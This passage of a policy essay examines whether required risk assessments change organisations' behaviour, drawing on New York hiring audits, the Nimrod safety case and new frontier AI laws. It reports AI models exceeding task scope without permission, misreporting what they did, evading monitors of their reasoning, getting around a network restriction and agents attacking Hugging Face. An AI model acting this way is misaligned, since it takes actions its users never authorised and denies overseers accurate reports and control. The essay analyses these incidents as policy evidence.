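The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some don't use such software, and the law applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider can't tell an employer that has no covered tool from one that has ignored the law. An employer with an unflattering audit also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, since publishing the audit could help a rejected applicant sue.

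Enforcement was weak too. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department in charge relied mostly on complaints and received two in the first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The law failed partly because the city didn't check compliance properly, so its failure doesn't show how employers would have behaved if they had expected an inspection.

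### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. A few years earlier, the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, partly to find hazards like this one.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his investigation for the government, the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry of Defence managed the project badly, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without properly reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have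 revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

The Nimrod Review traced the safety case's failure to a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People who believe this will see a safety case as documenting what they already know. The project had everything a process-based requirement might call for, including a hazard list, a method, an outside adviser and a final sign-off.

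One accident can't show how often safety cases fail, and investigators rarely spend two years examining a safety case unless the aircraft has crashed. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. He recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases", because the name "safety case" encourages writers to assume the aircraft is safe.

### How effort moves to the document

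Suppose a safety team has 100 hours left before a launch. It can run more tests, which may uncover a fault and delay the launch, or it can improve the report until every heading has a confident paragraph under it. If the regulator sees only the report, the company benefits more when the team works on the report, even if nobody lies in it.

The habit then grows stronger, because managers hire people who write good reports, and those people reuse the wording that the regulator accepted last time. The file gets longer and more uniform, and staff eventually begin to treat it as evidence that the product is safe. The document then makes the search for dangers seem unnecessary, as well as taking time away from it.

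Social scientists call this symbolic compliance. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman describes how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these helped and others were mostly for show. Judges gradually began to accept their existence as evidence that an employer treated people fairly. This is a serious danger for procedural review of AI, because a court with no other measure of good practice may adopt the one used by the companies it is judging.

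Writing an assessment can be useful in itself when the people writing it might act on what they learn. The chemical plants cut pollution partly because making a plan forced managers to look at waste they had never counted, and some found savings. A reviewer can make action more likely by checking some of the underlying work, because an organisation that submits a polished report on a weak test then risks being found out.

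### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes exceeded the scope of its task without asking and did not always accurately disclose what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

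The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original *Wall Street Journal* report didn't name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. There are no published scores, number of trials or written threshold. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. This is plausible, since a model that keeps trying when a task is hard may also keep trying when it lacks permission.

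Much more is available on the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card for it has separate sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, and includes results from two outside evaluators. Developers have a duty to publish a report only if they release a model, so the public learns least about the models they hold back. Researchers would need those cases to find out whether assessments stop releases.

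The decision shows that internal tests can stop a launch that a company had planned and could have profited from. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of legal duties. SB 53 was in force, but Jain referred to the company's own bar, not a legal one. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, politicians were investigating it, and a few days earlier it had paused much of its work after another model got around a network restriction during training. Crediting the law would require knowing what OpenAI would have done that month without it.

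Customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised and then misreports them, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A developer would have less commercial reason to hold back a model that is excellent at its work but could help a terrorist make a virus, because almost no paying customer would notice the danger.

A company can also change a standard it set voluntarily. OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.2 may have been far more honest than the shelved GPT-6.1, but without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed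 the problem or accepted more dishonesty.

### Measuring the new laws

No study appears to have compared developers' behaviour before and after SB 53 or the EU Code. It is early for such a study, since SB 53 is less than a year old and the European Commission's enforcement powers are newer.

The small number of developers will remain a problem. Bennear studied 31,000 plants, but a study of frontier AI might have only six companies. If each company's testing were equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all six would improve about 1.6% of the time (0.5^6), and at least five would improve about 11% of the time. Only a unanimous result would be persuasive, and even that would have other explanations, because every developer tightened its controls after the summer's attacks or at least had good reason to.

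Researchers also lack a natural comparison group. California's law covers all the leading American developers. In Europe, a researcher could compare signatories of the Code with Meta, but Meta chose not to sign, much as the companies with environmental management systems chose to adopt them.

A better design would use differences in what each law covers. Only the EU Code covers harmful manipulation, for example. If the Code affects what companies do, signatories' work on manipulation should have grown faster after mid-2025 than their work on topics that no law mentions. Reed and colleagues' grades for model reports from spring 2025 offer a baseline for documents, but symbolic compliance would raise those grades too. Staff hours spent on testing, delayed launches and safeguards added after a bad result would be much better measures, but companies publish few of them.

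### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Three conditions recur in the cases that worked: someone could measure the result within a reasonable time, someone outside the organisation checked, and the organisation gained something by acting on what it found.

| Case | Could anyone measure the result soon? | Who checked? | Did acting on the findings pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical plans | Yes, from yearly releases | State regulators, better for some chemicals than others | Often, through lower chemical costs | Larger cuts, fading after about six years |
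| Juice hazard plans | Yes, from illnesses and tests for germs | FDA inspectors | Yes, since an outbreak can ruin a brand | 462–508 fewer illnesses a year |
| New York hiring audits | Partly, from selection rates | Almost nobody | Often not, since a bad audit invites lawsuits | 18 audits from 391 employers |
| Nimrod safety case | No, since fatal fires were very rare | An adviser that hadn't properly read the reports | Not for the contractor, which wanted to finish the job | A fatal hazard that nobody corrected |

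These few cases come from different fields, so they suggest what matters but don't prove it. The evidence on checking is more direct. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. In Gujarat, pollution fell after the regulator began rechecking auditors' readings and the plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors.

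Some of the dangers of frontier AI can be measured. A developer can count successful jailbreaks, escapes from test environments and agents' unauthorised actions every week, and soon see whether a new safeguard helps. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such feedback. If, to use invented figures, the industry would cause one every 50 years on average and a process duty would halve that rate, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 82% without the duty (e^(−10/50)) and 90% with it (e^(−10/100)). A decade without one would therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the law worked, and people might well conclude that frontier models were safe without it.

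Regulators can use smaller incidents as a substitute, as aviation does with near misses, but only if those incidents resemble the feared disaster. A fall in the number of escapes from test environments is evidence about loss of control, but not about biological weapons. Reporting thresholds create the same problem here as in Massachusetts. A California official who counted only the incidents reportable under SB 53 would have missed the Hugging Face attack, the most important incident of the year.

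Outside inspection is possible in Europe, but California has no comparable inspector. Evidence from toxic chemicals suggests that enforcement will have the most effect on properties a regulator can easily retest, such as resistance to jailbreaks, and less on judgements about whether a novice could make a virus.

The developer's stake also varies and is strongest for faults that customers would notice, like those of GPT-6.1 Astra. A duty to document assessments is therefore likely to improve frontier developers' conduct first on failures that are frequent, visible and commercially embarrassing. For rare catastrophes, all three conditions are weak, and experience in other fields gives little reason to expect a written assessment to change the decision without an inspector or a required response.
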